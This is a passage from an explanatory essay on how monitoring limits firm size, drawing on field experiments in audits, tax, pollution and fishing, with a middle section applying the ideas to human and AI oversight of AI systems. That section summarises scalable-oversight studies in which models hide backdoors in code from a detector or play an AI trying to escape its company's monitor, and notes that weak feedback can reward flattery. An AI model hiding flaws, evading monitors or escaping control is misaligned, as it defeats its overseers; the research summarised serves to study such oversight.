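Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing tasks between workers by how easy the tasks are to measure. One assembler could do only spokes, under strict checks, while another greases hubs for a fixed wage. They also expect pay per piece to be especially harmful in large hierarchies, where people share work and it is hard to tell who contributed what. Unpredictable timing does not solve the problem, because the inspector misses the same things every day. Taking apart a few randomly chosen hubs would help more. This check is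 expensive, but it covers both tasks, and an assembler cannot tell which hubs the owner will open.

### When each layer judges the next one less well

Mistakes alone need not limit a firm's size. In Holmstrom and Tirole's version of the hierarchy, avoiding work is worth 1 to an employee, a production worker brings in 10, and a shirker loses his whole wage if a check catches him. Suppose everyone earns 5, a check catches a shirker with probability d, and there are no false alarms. A supervisor with s subordinates checks each with probability 1/s, so a subordinate works if 5d/s is at least 1, which allows a span of up to 5d. If d is 0.9 at every level, each layer can be 4.5 times as large as the one above it, however many layers there are.

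Now suppose the detection rate falls by a fifth with each step down. This could happen if the work becomes more specialized towards the bottom, so that the owner knows what a good manager does, but a section head has little idea what a good welder does. The layers in the table include the owner, who would make 10 by working alone.

| Layers | Detection rate at the lowest step | Span at the lowest step | Production workers | Profit | Profit if d stayed at 90% |
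|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 | 72% | 3.6 | 16 | 59 | 79 |
| 4 | 58% | 2.9 | 47 | 130 | 332 |
| 5 | 46% | 2.3 | 107 | 201 | 1,471 |
| 6 | 37% | 1.8 | 198 | 116 | 6,597 |

The owner stops at five layers. In Calvo and Wellisz's argument, each new layer gets the same terms as the one above, but here she can copy the wage and not the quality of the checks. She has to check more often to make up for the poorer checks, so each supervisor gets fewer subordinates. If each supervisor has s subordinates, a new production worker brings in 10, costs 5 and takes up 1/s of the time of a supervisor who used to produce 10 himself. Hiring him is profitable only if s is more than 2, which requires a detection rate above 40%. Changing the bottom layer's wage would not help, because 5 is already the most profitable wage there whatever the detection rate.

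If inspectors' accuracy declines but levels off above 40%, the firm could still grow without limit, though each supervisor would oversee fewer people. Firms can also slow the decline, for example by promoting good welders to supervise welding. People who oversee AI can't do this once the system is better at the task than anyone they could appoint.

### How accurately people check AI

Three groups of researchers have recently measured how well people do in this position. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people recruited online judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. More careful raters had already labelled the sentences. An AI fact-checker with a search engine also judged them.

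In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave people questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, each with two possible answers. Participants were told that the AI was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people discussed four questions each with an OpenAI model. In the second, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

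*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,886 questions on expert knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 people answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Because the people answered the questions instead of marking the model's answers, the study tests whether they know enough to correct the model.

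| Study | People alone | AI alone | People and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 75.1% (80.6% by majority vote) | 87.7% | 89.3% (91.3% if people see the evidence the AI found) |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 73% (ten people) | 75% | 74% (73% with AI-written research tips) |
| Xu and colleagues | 43.5% (49.9% by majority vote) | 68.9% | 69.3% |

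These figures give the share of correct judgments, which can be high even when checks are useless as a deterrent. In both of Recchia and colleagues' studies, someone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 75% with a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of zero. Both rates can be worked out for the first study. The AI's original answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, or 192 times in all, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases, a detection rate of about 38%. An overall score of 71% then implies that they rejected about 18% of the AI's correct answers. So d − f is about 0.2, and an inspector this good needs about five times as many checks as a perfect one. This may overstate how well people caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI itself argued for the right answer during the conversation.

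More effort did not help much in the second study. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, including the wrong answers, even when they earned $15 for each question they got right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that any evidence for part of an answer made people trust all of it. Of the ten people who worked without AI, two scored higher than all 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, though two others did very badly.

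Jain and colleagues got better results by sending people only the sentences on which their AI fact-checker was least confident. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. On the 280 least confident sentences, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Having people judge those sentences and the AI judge the rest produced the 89.3% in the table. People relied on the AI too much when it showed them its verdict and confidence. When it showed only search results and quotations, they did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong, but this help stopped working as they gained practice.

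In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the same method added only 0.4 percentage points. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. There was no good way to find those questions, because the AI was about equally confident whether it was right or wrong. On the hardest questions, showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their score from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But most of the gain came from questions where the AI's suggestions were correct, so people were adopting its answers rather than catching its errors. Breaking questions into smaller parts helped with long documents but not with detecting deception.

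The people in these experiments were mostly not experts in the subjects, and specialists would probably do better. But models much stronger than GPT-4 and GPT-5-mini now exist, and their mistakes are likely harder to spot. If people reward whatever looks right, AI systems may also respond like Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can reward answers that only seem good, such as misleading information or flattery.

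### When checking is easier than doing

One reply is that a checker need not be as capable as the worker. The bicycle owner can feel that a wheel is loose without being able to build one. A computer may be unable to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but it can check a proposed answer almost instantly by multiplying the factors. If the work of AI systems is also easier to check than to do, d may stay high and f low despite a large gap in ability.

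The advantage does not extend to all work. According to Recchia and colleagues, Sinha and others found in 2025 that language models often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly faulty program, even when they can write a correct one. A program may pass every obvious test and fail on an unusual input, and the checker has to find that input. Legal advice can be even harder to check, because there may be no test to run.

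Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how checking changes with ability in four games between AI models, where one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They gave each model separate Elo ratings, as used in chess, for the two roles and compared these with its general ability, as measured by users' votes between chatbots.

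- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy by discussion and voting. General ability helped the villagers more than the enemy.
- In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a third. Abler judges did better, but abler debaters were no better at misleading them.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and the other looks for it. Ability helped the attacker more, although the detector started with an advantage.
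- In Wargames, one model plays an AI that tries to escape from its company, and the other plays its monitor. Abler monitors did better and abler escapers did not.

Three of the four games therefore favour the checker as models improve. In Backdoor Code, the exception, abler attackers more often produced flaws that worked, but they did not hide them better. The models were playing roles assigned in their instructions, though, and a system that deceived without being told to might behave differently.

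### Several steps of oversight

If the gap between a checker and an AI system is too wide, the checker could close it in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly abler one, which then becomes the trusted checker of one abler still. Engels and colleagues use the standard Elo formula for the chance that a checker with game rating G succeeds against a model with rating H:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

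A checker succeeds 50% of the time when its rating equals that of what it checks, and one time in eleven on average when it is 400 points behind. Every step has to succeed, so the whole chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding a step makes each gap smaller but adds another chance to fail.

Suppose that the final model is 800 points above the first checker in general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill at both checking and deceiving. Suppose also that checking is easier than deceiving, which puts a checker 400 points ahead of a model of equal ability. With a single step, the checker is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each checker is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time. A fifth step lowers that figure slightly. Without the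 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 1% of the time and two steps 0.8%. Engels and colleagues found more generally that extra steps help when the game favours the checker, and that a single step is best when it favours the model being checked.

They then applied the formula to their own games, with a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps for each game. The chain succeeded 9.4% of the time in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate, where a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In all four games, the success rate generally fell as the gap widened.

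These figures are calculated from games that each tested a single step of oversight, and nobody played out the whole chain. They also assume that the steps are independent, but an error at one step could make errors at later steps more or less likely. All the checkers were AI models, so the figures do not show how well a person would do at the first step.

The success rates multiply down the chain just as control does in Williamson's firm. The owner in Calvo and Wellisz's model avoids this by giving badly supervised employees more supervision. In a chain of AI models, more checks of the same kind help only if the checker's errors vary from one check to the next. A flaw that the checker cannot recognize will pass every time, and the flawed model then checks the next model.

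## Field experiments on the chance of being checked

The condition p(d − f)F ≥ b describes someone who weighs what he gains by cheating against the expected penalty. Economists call him a rational cheater, and everyone in the Calvo and Wellisz firm is one. Researchers have tested whether people behave this way by varying how often, or how predictably, they are checked. The response is hard to measure because more inspections can uncover more cheating even while people cheat less. The most convincing experiments therefore measure cheating separately from the inspections.

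### Raising the odds of an audit

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, more than the village government's usual annual budget. A team of elected villagers bought the materials and hired the workers, so its members had many chances to steal. The government's audit agency normally visited about 4% of these projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come. Olken chose these villages by picking whole subdistricts at random, because officials might otherwise have expected auditors in a neighbouring village to visit them too.

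When the roads were finished, engineers with no connection to the auditors dug ten holes at random places in each one to estimate how much material it contained. Nobody had told the villagers that the engineers would come. Surveyors asked about local prices and wages. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent, and counted the difference as missing. Some material gets lost even when nobody steals, so he also built four short test roads to measure how much.

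When villages faced the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% when an audit was certain. Other ways of calculating the reduction give between 5 and 9 percentage points, and Olken settles on about 8. The smallest of these estimates could be due to chance. Missing spending did not differ significantly between villages that auditors visited during construction and those they visited only after the engineers had finished measuring. The reduction therefore seems to come from the threat of an audit rather than from corrections the auditors demanded.

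Almost a fifth of the money still went missing where an audit was certain. The auditors found faults in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as incomplete receipts, and did not prove theft. They read their findings aloud at village meetings, which could embarrass officials, but prosecutions were rare.

The deterrence condition gives a rough idea of how little officials had to fear. Raising p from 4% to 100% multiplies the expected penalty by 25. If officials weigh each theft separately, the thefts that stopped were those where the penalty after an audit was between 1 and 25 times the gain. About 70% of the missing money kept disappearing, so for most thefts the penalty must have been smaller than the gain. This share is uncertain because, as Olken warns, the level of missing spending depends on his test roads. A larger penalty seems to have helped. Where the village head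 faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that only 6% of spending went missing in audited villages.

Officials also cheated where it was hardest to see. They overstated quantities but accurately reported prices, which anyone could compare with a supplier's. When an audit was certain, relatives of the project's officials got more of the jobs, and the auditors did not examine hiring. Olken notes that officials might hire relatives for innocent reasons, such as trusting them to work hard. But the change also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's assembler, who moves his effort to whatever the inspector measures.

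Olken also tried to get villagers to do the monitoring by sending out hundreds of invitations, in some villages, to the meetings where officials account for their spending. About 40% more people came, but total missing spending hardly fell. The invitations did reduce missing wages, perhaps because workers had a personal reason to notice when wages went missing, while nobody in particular lost out when gravel disappeared.

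The control villages already faced a 4% chance of an audit, so the experiment cannot show whether rare audits deter anyone, or how much of the 8 points a 20% chance would have achieved. An owner who can check only a small share of the work would most like to know the effect of such low chances.

A Danish experiment provides some evidence that people respond to intermediate probabilities of being audited. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

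According to an earlier version of the paper, auditors in the first round found that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties such as employers reported directly to the tax authority, and on 37% of the income that only the taxpayers reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so people evaded tax on roughly 2% of the total, and almost nine tenths of that evasion was in the other 5%. These figures include only the evasion that auditors found.

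When employers report wages, the tax authority can in effect check every taxpayer at almost no cost. A worker who wanted to hide his wages would need his employer's help, much as an assembler in Tsumagari's model has to bribe two supervisors. This may be why most people pay their taxes even where, as in the American example, the expected audit penalty is only about two cents per dollar underpaid.

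Kleven and colleagues found that people who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income the next year. The threatening letters also raised it, and letters that gave a higher probability of an audit raised it more. Taxpayers seldom see enough audits to learn the true probability, so both audits and letters can change their beliefs about it.

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how much an employer monitored telephone call centre employees. Many employees behaved like rational cheaters, but a substantial proportion did not respond to changes in monitoring. Whether they responded was related to how they thought the employer treated them in general.

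People who work without being watched could considerably change the theory of firm size. Suppose the bicycle owner pays assemblers $900 a week, and each brings in $3,000 if he works. If more than 30% of them would work a full week unwatched, she would make money without watching anyone, even if the others did nothing. She could then hire any number of assemblers without supervisors, though a job without checks would soon attract people who wanted to do nothing. Employees who shirk no matter how often they are checked have the opposite effect, which is worst when they are managers near the top.

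### When the people who check misreport

Olken's auditors seem to have reported fairly honestly, since they gave better administrative scores to villages where the engineers found less money missing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, by contrast, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

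In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a way to make pollution audits more truthful. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. They later linked the auditors' pay to accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

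Of these experiments, this one comes closest to checking two layers down. Its results support the idea that re-checks can keep supervisors honest and that the people they supervise then behave better. But it changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the re-checks would have achieved if factories had still chosen and paid their auditors.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists tested whether more inspections by the regulator itself would help. They doubled the inspection rate for randomly chosen factories in Gujarat, but compliance improved only slightly. They argue that the regulator was already inspecting the factories it suspected most, while the random visits found fewer extreme violators.

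The employees in Calvo and Wellisz's model are identical, so a supervisor gains nothing by singling some of them out. A regulator with some idea of who is cheating may prevent more violations by checking the likely cheaters first. If she punishes only extreme violations, doubling p does little to deter minor ones, because F is close to zero for them. For example, if the workshop owner fined assemblers only for wheels that fell off, she could double her checks without getting slightly loose wheels tightened.

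Teachers in Italian primary schools had a reason to want good results from tests that they helped to administer. *When the Cat Is Near, the Mice Won't Play*, by Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco, studies the national tests that all second and fifth graders took in 2009/10. In most classes, a teacher from the same school gave the test and reported the answers with the class's own teacher. In about 2,000 of the 30,000 classes in each grade, chosen at random, an outsider supervised the test and reported the answers. Most of the outsiders were retired teachers or teachers from other kinds of school.

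The share of correct answers was 3.6 to 5.4 percentage points lower in classes with an outsider than in schools without one, depending on the grade and subject. For fifth-grade maths, the gap was 1.7 points in northern Italy and 6.0 in the south. Slightly fewer pupils reported being too nervous to find the answers when an outsider was there, which makes it less likely that the stranger simply distracted them. Answers also varied more in classes with an outsider. In the south, the weaker pupils lost the most points and the spread of scores within a class was about 12% wider. Copying between pupils, or teachers giving out answers, would produce the more uniform results found in the unsupervised classes. Bertoni and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to cheating, which could be by pupils, teachers or both.

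The tests did not affect teachers' pay or schools' funding, so nobody had much to gain directly from cheating. But schools cared about their reputations, and teachers may have expected officials to use the results against them one day. Because cheating was unlikely to be punished, even a small gain made it worthwhile.

One finding does not fit a strict rational-cheater model. In fifth-grade maths, classes without an outsider scored 0.8 points lower if another class in the school had one. Their teachers knew the outsider would stay with his assigned class, so they had nothing to fear from him. Bertoni and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have worried about him anyway, or may not have wanted to embarrass a colleague whose supervised class would look bad next to theirs. If the second explanation is right, checking one teacher also restrains others who are not at risk of being checked,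 which the Calvo and Wellisz model does not allow for.

### Learning the inspector's habits

The inspection models predict that people who know when a check will come will cheat at other times. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) tested this in Chile, which bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, each September while it breeds. Fish vendors there travel in groups, each following a weekly circuit of street markets. The national fisheries service agreed to send inspectors to 83 of 106 circuits, chosen at random, during the 2015 ban. Vendors caught selling illegal hake faced a $200 fine and lost the fish.

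Inspectors visited some circuits at the same times every week and others on a schedule that was hard to predict. Separately, they visited some groups of vendors once a week and others twice. To measure sales, researchers sent people posing as ordinary shoppers to ask for hake. Some areas also received leaflets, letters and posters asking consumers not to buy hake. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of stalls selling hake, compared with circuits that had neither inspections nor the main information campaign.

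| Inspections | Fresh hake on display | Hake in any form |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable times | −9 | −6 |
| Unpredictable times | −24 | −19 |
| Twice a week | −6 | −7 |
| Once a week | −20 | −16 |

The figures for predictable visits and for visits twice a week could both be due to chance. The standard errors are 7 to 10 points, so the gaps between schedules are uncertain too. The unpredictable schedule cost the fisheries service about 10% more to run and had about three times the effect on total hake sales.

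Some vendors hid their hake, often in a cooler behind the price board, and sold it to people who asked. Others displayed it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. Inspectors were much less likely to fine these vendors, although the ban covered frozen hake too. Stalls with a freezer were no more likely to sell "frozen" fish than stalls without one, and many vendors admitted to the shoppers that it was fresh. Among vendors still selling hake, the share claiming it was frozen rose from 16% in the week of 3 September to 71% in the last week of the month.

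Hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other schedule. The harm done by frequent visits is consistent with the deterrence condition, in which a higher p helps only if its product with d and F rises. A second weekly visit doubles p, but it also gives vendors another chance to learn where inspectors look and which excuses they accept. If this cuts d, the detection rate, by more than half, the extra visits weaken deterrence. The later version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's *Slippery Fish*, gives the same explanation for why both predictable and frequent audits worked less well.

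In Denmark, by contrast, being audited made people more honest. One possible explanation is that a thorough audit convinces a taxpayer that the authority can find hidden income, while a lenient visit shows a vendor how to get past the next inspector. Whether experience with checks helps or hurts would then depend on how good the checks are.

Vendors can also warn each other, which makes the comparison group less reliable. Hiding and freezing occurred at about 4% of stalls in uninspected markets within ten kilometres of inspected ones, and at none in those farther away. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak's estimate of the effect of unpredictable visits became slightly larger when they allowed for links between markets. Some stalls in inspected markets closed during the ban, so the estimates for the remaining stalls may understate the effect.

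The American government measured some air pollution on an even more predictable schedule. Many of its monitors ran only every sixth day, on dates that anyone could know in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to compare those days with the rest. Air in the monitored areas was dirtier when the monitors were off, particularly in cities at risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments deliberately contributed to the difference.

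No one randomized the calendar, but a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn, so ordinary weekly traffic cannot explain the pattern. The models predict this pattern when the chance of a check is always 0 or 1. The polluters and local officials could not hide pollution from the monitor while it was running, but they could time it for when the monitor was off.

A check can also lose its surprise when people see the inspector coming. In *Visible or Covert?*, Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber (2026) analysed 178,686 inspection records from PostAuto, Switzerland's largest regional bus operator. Passengers board without showing a ticket, and inspectors make spot checks in uniform or in plain clothes. A first offence costs 100 Swiss francs. Inspectors in uniform caught 0.156 fewer fare evaders per hour than those in plain clothes, a difference of about 26% of the average. The estimates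 favoured plain clothes in 91.8% of the situations studied.

The bus company did not assign uniforms at random. Wallimann and colleagues compared inspections that were similar in local population, ticket ownership and earlier inspection activity, but a difference they could not observe might still explain part of the gap. The records also count only evaders who got caught. A uniform may have deterred some passengers, who bought a ticket when they saw it, but it may only have helped others escape by getting off the bus.

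Whether uniformed or plain-clothes inspectors reduce evasion more over a year is a separate question. A uniformed inspector warns passengers on his own bus but may also persuade others that inspections are common. Wallimann and colleagues cite a 2018 Belgian survey that found less evasion among people who thought an inspection was likely. If an operator used only plain-clothes inspectors, they would catch more people on each bus, but the passengers they did not reach might never learn that anyone was checking.

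### Rational cheaters and short chains

The evidence for rational cheating is strongest when people know the chance or the timing of a check. Theft in villages fell when an audit was certain, Danish taxpayers declared more when a letter told them an audit was more likely, and American cities had cleaner air on the days when it was monitored. Cheating also moved to things that were poorly checked, such as fish kept in coolers and the quantity of gravel. These results fit people who respond to p, d and F.

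The sizes of the effects suggest that these people respond to the quality and timing of checks as well as their number. In Indonesia, making an audit 25 times as likely cut missing spending by about 30%. In Gujarat, doubling the number of inspections changed little. In Chile, inspectors did better with an unpredictable schedule, and more visits did not help. An owner who adds checks without considering what they can find, or what happens to the people caught, may therefore get much less deterrence than the condition pF ≥ b implies.

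The model fits some people less well. Some call-centre employees ignored the monitoring rate, and some Italian teachers held back even when no outsider was watching. Danish taxpayers declared 63% of the income that only they reported. Unless they greatly overestimated the chance of an audit or had no way to hide the money, many of them must have had other reasons to be honest. These results contradict the assumption in Calvo and Wellisz's proof that every employee responds to checks in the same way. A mixed workforce need not bring back a size limit, but the owner can no longer predict each layer's effort from pay and check rates alone.

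The experiments also avoided the problem that an owner is tempted to skip checks that find nothing. In Indonesia, auditors visited one village in each treated subdistrict early on to show that the threat was real, and later carried out all the promised audits. The Chilean fisheries service agreed to follow schedules set by the researchers.

None of these studies tests a tall hierarchy. The Danish, Chilean and Swiss studies each look at one step, between an inspector and the people he inspects. The Indonesian, Italian and Gujarati studies involve two steps, because the checkers might also lie. In Chile, fishermen who supplied inspected markets were more likely to report lower earnings than the year before, so the effects spread along the supply chain. But fishermen sell to vendors rather than work for them.

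The competing theories differ most at the bottom of tall firms, where losses have either multiplied many times or not at all. A test would have to change the checks on managers near the top and measure the work of people several layers below them. It would also have to adjust each supervisor's span as Calvo and Wellisz's model requires, because otherwise effort should weaken down the hierarchy even if the model is right.

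## Models that limit size again despite random checks

A supervisor's only job in the Calvo and Wellisz firm is to watch people, so control losses do not build up. Later models keep the unannounced checks but change the supervisor's role. In some, supervisors can collude with the people they check, which can limit a firm's size, as in Datta's example. In others, managers do more than supervise, or know things that a check does not reveal.

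### When every manager's effort counts

Qian combined Williamson's model with Calvo and Wellisz's. The checks are still random, and keeping an employee at an effort of a still takes a wage of s times v(a), the burden of that effort. The change is in what the firm earns. In the Calvo and Wellisz firm, M assemblers who each work a share aₙ of the week bring in PMaₙ. In Qian's, as Mookherjee sets it out, they bring in

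P × M × a₂ × a₃ × … × aₙ,

where a₂ is the effort of the owner's direct subordinates and aₙ that of the assemblers. Each layer of managers makes an intermediate product, "managerial effectiveness", which the next layer needs for its own work. A manager who works 90% of the week therefore costs the firm a tenth of the output of everyone below him. Giving him fewer subordinates makes up for the checks he misses, but the tenth is still gone.

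If people can only work fully or not at all, the firm can still grow without limit, because the owner pays everyone enough to work and every factor in the product is 1.

Qian's other case lets effort take any value and makes the burden of effort rise without bound as it approaches a full week. Nobody then works full time at any wage, so each layer multiplies output by a factor below 1. If everyone works 95% of the week, a firm with ten layers of employees gets 60% of its full output and one with fifty gets 8%. Mookherjee concludes that revenue shrinks towards zero as layers are added, and that the firm's size therefore has a limit.

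Goubko and Mishin, by contrast, say Qian proves that profit keeps rising with the size of the firm, although each additional worker adds less than the last. They group him with Beckmann among those who found that a hierarchy's costs cannot stop a firm from growing.

The two accounts disagree on one step in Mookherjee's argument, where he assumes that everyone's effort stays below a full week by a margin that does not shrink as the firm grows. If the burden of effort rises without bound as effort nears a full week, the owner cannot get 100% effort but can still pay for 99% or 99.9%. The owner of a large firm has good reason to do so for senior managers, because their effort multiplies the work of thousands of people.

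In this example, the burden of effort a is 45a/(1 − a) dollars a week, which is $180 at 80% effort, $405 at 90% and $4,455 at 99%. Each supervisor oversees five people, so wages are five times the burden. An assembler would bring in $3,000 if everyone worked fully. In one firm everyone works 80% of the week, while in the other the share of the week that people shirk halves with each step up. Assemblers in the second firm therefore work 80%, their supervisors 90%, the managers above them 95%, and so on. The profits below are in thousands of dollars a week.

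| Layers | Assemblers | Output kept, everyone at 80% | Profit | Output kept, effort rising with rank | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 64% | 21 | 72% | 21 |
| 4 | 125 | 51% | 53 | 68% | 72 |
| 5 | 625 | 41% | 66 | 67% | 284 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 33% | −443 | 66% | 1,253 |
| 7 | 15,625 | 26% | −5,289 | 65% | 5,895 |

The first owner should stop at five layers, much like Williamson's, but the second can keep adding layers indefinitely. Her managers' pay roughly doubles with each step up, but each layer has a fifth as many people as the one below, so each new layer costs less than half as much per assembler as the one before. However tall her firm gets, it keeps at least 65% of its full output and earns at least $357 a week from each assembler.

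So the model as Mookherjee describes it has no size limit, at least with this burden of effort. If the burden climbed far more steeply near the full week, managers' effort might rise too slowly to prevent a size limit. A fixed ceiling on effort would certainly restore the limit. If nobody could work more than 95% of the week at any salary, the share of output that reached the bottom would fall towards zero as layers were added, while assemblers would still have to earn enough to come to work.

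The disagreement may also come from a difference in what is held fixed. In Qian's set-up, the firm's stock of capital determines the number of production workers. With that number given, adding layers eventually destroys revenue, as Mookherjee says, so each size of firm has a best number of layers, but this does not limit the size itself. In *Generalizing incentives and loss of control in an optimal hierarchy* (2003), Meagher lists determining the hierarchy's size within the model as one of his additions to earlier work on incentives and control, which suggests that others had taken the size as given.

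Qian finds that effort and wages fall from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom. He also finds that as a firm expands without better technology, its top managers work harder and earn more, its workers do less and earn less, and pay becomes more unequal. The second firm in the table fits this pattern. Its owner's direct subordinates earn $4,275 a week with four layers and $35,775 with seven.

The table holds assemblers at 80% for simplicity, but the owner would do better to let their effort fall as the firm grows. If the managers above an assembler keep a share Y of his output, she chooses his effort to maximize

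3,000Ya − 225a/(1 − a).

When she supervises him herself, Y is 1, and her best choice is to buy 73% of his week for $597. In the seven-layer firm, Y is 0.82, so his effort is worth less to her, and her best choice is to buy 70% of his week for $518.

Goubko and Mishin also report that the best span in Qian's model is always more than e, about 2.72. The number e tends to appear when economists treat layers as divisible. For example, a workforce of N with a span of s has ln N/ln s layers, so an owner who wants to minimize the number of layers times the span minimizes s/ln s, which is lowest when s is e. Qian used optimal control, a method usually applied to quantities that change continuously. Van Zandt (1995), in *Continuous approximations in the study of hierarchies*, shows that a continuous range of layers is a poor approximation of a real hierarchy, so the lower bound on spans deserves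 less trust than the pattern in pay. The table above uses whole layers, so it does not depend on this approximation.

In Goubko and Mishin's own model, managers' effort also multiplies output and nobody can reach full effort, but only some firms have a size limit. A manager's pay is proportional to the size of his unit raised to some power. Profit eventually falls as the firm grows if that power is above 1, but there may be no limit if it is below 1. They put the power at between 0.2 and 0.4 for real managers. At 0.3, a manager with twice as many people under him earns 23% more. These values are well below 1, so firms may be able to grow without limit, but Goubko and Mishin caution that settling the question would take better estimates of the model's parameters.

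### What managers do besides supervise

Mookherjee's more basic objection to Qian's model is that it does not explain why a supervisor's effort should matter except through the effort of the people he supervises. Managers may do other things as well, he writes, but the model leaves them out. Any size limit it produces would therefore come from a loss that Qian assumed.

A defender could answer with a passage that Mookherjee himself quotes from Alfred Chandler, a historian of American business, who wrote that executives "coordinate, appraise and plan". Appraising people is supervision, which the Calvo and Wellisz model already covers, but coordinating and planning are separate tasks. A manager who forgets to order spokes leaves every team under him with nothing to build, however closely their supervisors watch them. The harm from his neglect grows with the number of people who depend on him,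 as in Qian's formula.

This justifies some direct effect of managers' effort, though perhaps not the full multiplication. The formula assumes that nobody below a manager can make up any of his shortfall. In a real firm, a supervisor who sees the spokes running out may order them himself, and a workshop that builds the same bicycle every week needs little planning. If subordinates could make up half of any shortfall, a manager at 80% effort would reduce the output below him by 10%. The multiplication seems most plausible for firms whose plans change often and where only the manager knows enough to change them.

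### Planning that takes longer in a taller firm

Even hard-working managers need time to plan. In *The Internal Organization of the Firm and the Shape of Average Costs*, Keren and Levhari (1983) modelled a firm with production workers and administrators. The firm produces less when the administrators take longer to coordinate it. Qian's model generalizes theirs and the other two.

In an earlier paper, *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979), they look for the shape that lets such a firm oversee a given number of production units at the lowest cost, counting both managers' wages and the cost of slow decisions. Their general result is that spans should widen from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom.

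In one example, a manager needs one day of planning for each direct subordinate, and a plan has to pass through every layer before work can start. A firm with 120 assemblers could have spans of 3, 5 and 8 from top to bottom, which takes 16 days and 19 managers, including the owner. Reversing the order to 8, 5 and 3 would still take 16 days but need 49 managers. The delay is the sum of the spans, so their order doesn't affect it. Wide spans at the bottom save many salaries because most managers work at that level.

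Spans of 4, 5 and 6 would cut the delay to 15 days but need 25 managers. The more a firm cares about speed relative to wages, the more equal its spans should be, and if wages did not matter, all the spans would be identical. In Holmstrom and Tirole's version of the Calvo and Wellisz hierarchy, spans instead widen towards the top, so the two theories predict different shapes that can be checked against an organization chart.

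The 1983 paper examines whether delay makes average costs rise in large firms. With spans of five, each new layer adds five days of planning and multiplies the workforce by five, so delay grows much more slowly than the firm. If every five days of delay reduce output by 5%, doubling the firm lowers output per assembler by about 2.2%. If specialized tools make each assembler 3% more productive whenever the firm doubles, the gain exceeds the loss at any size. But if each week of delay does more damage than the last, perhaps because the bicycles miss the spring season, the losses eventually exceed the gains. Keren and Levhari found conditions under which average costs eventually rise even though larger workforces are more productive. They concluded that firms have a size limit "under reasonable, though not all, conditions".

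This limit requires only that plans pass through the layers one after another and that lateness keeps reducing output. Unannounced checks cannot remove it, since it applies even if every manager works a full week. A firm can shorten the delay by letting people lower down decide more. *The Comparative Statics of Optimal Hierarchies* (Chen and Suen, 2017) models a firm whose workers pass problems they cannot solve up to their bosses, and which incurs a penalty each time a problem goes up a layer. A higher penalty leads the firm to use fewer layers and to train everyone better, especially the people at the bottom. The paper quotes an account of Boeing after 1964, when a few months' delay would have lost it orders for new aircraft, and the company drastically cut its design time.

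### Private knowledge at every layer

In the Calvo and Wellisz model, the owner knows exactly what a full week of work produces, so she needs checks only to learn whether people worked. *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, working paper 1990, journal article 1995) assumes instead that subordinates know more than the owner about what the firm can do. Like the assembler who can blame bad parts, a subordinate can use this knowledge to get extra pay, which the owner can reduce only by accepting less work.

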